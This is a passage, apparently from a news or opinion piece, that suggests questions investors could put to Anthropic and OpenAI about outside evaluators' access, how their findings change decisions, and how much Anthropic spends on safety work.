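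Investors could start with the promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They could ask how many problems those evaluators have reported, how many decisions changed as a result, and who decides when an evaluator and the lab disagree. They could also ask Anthropic how much it spends on safety, which its prospectus doesn't disclose. Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, so it evidently keeps some of the records it would need to answer.
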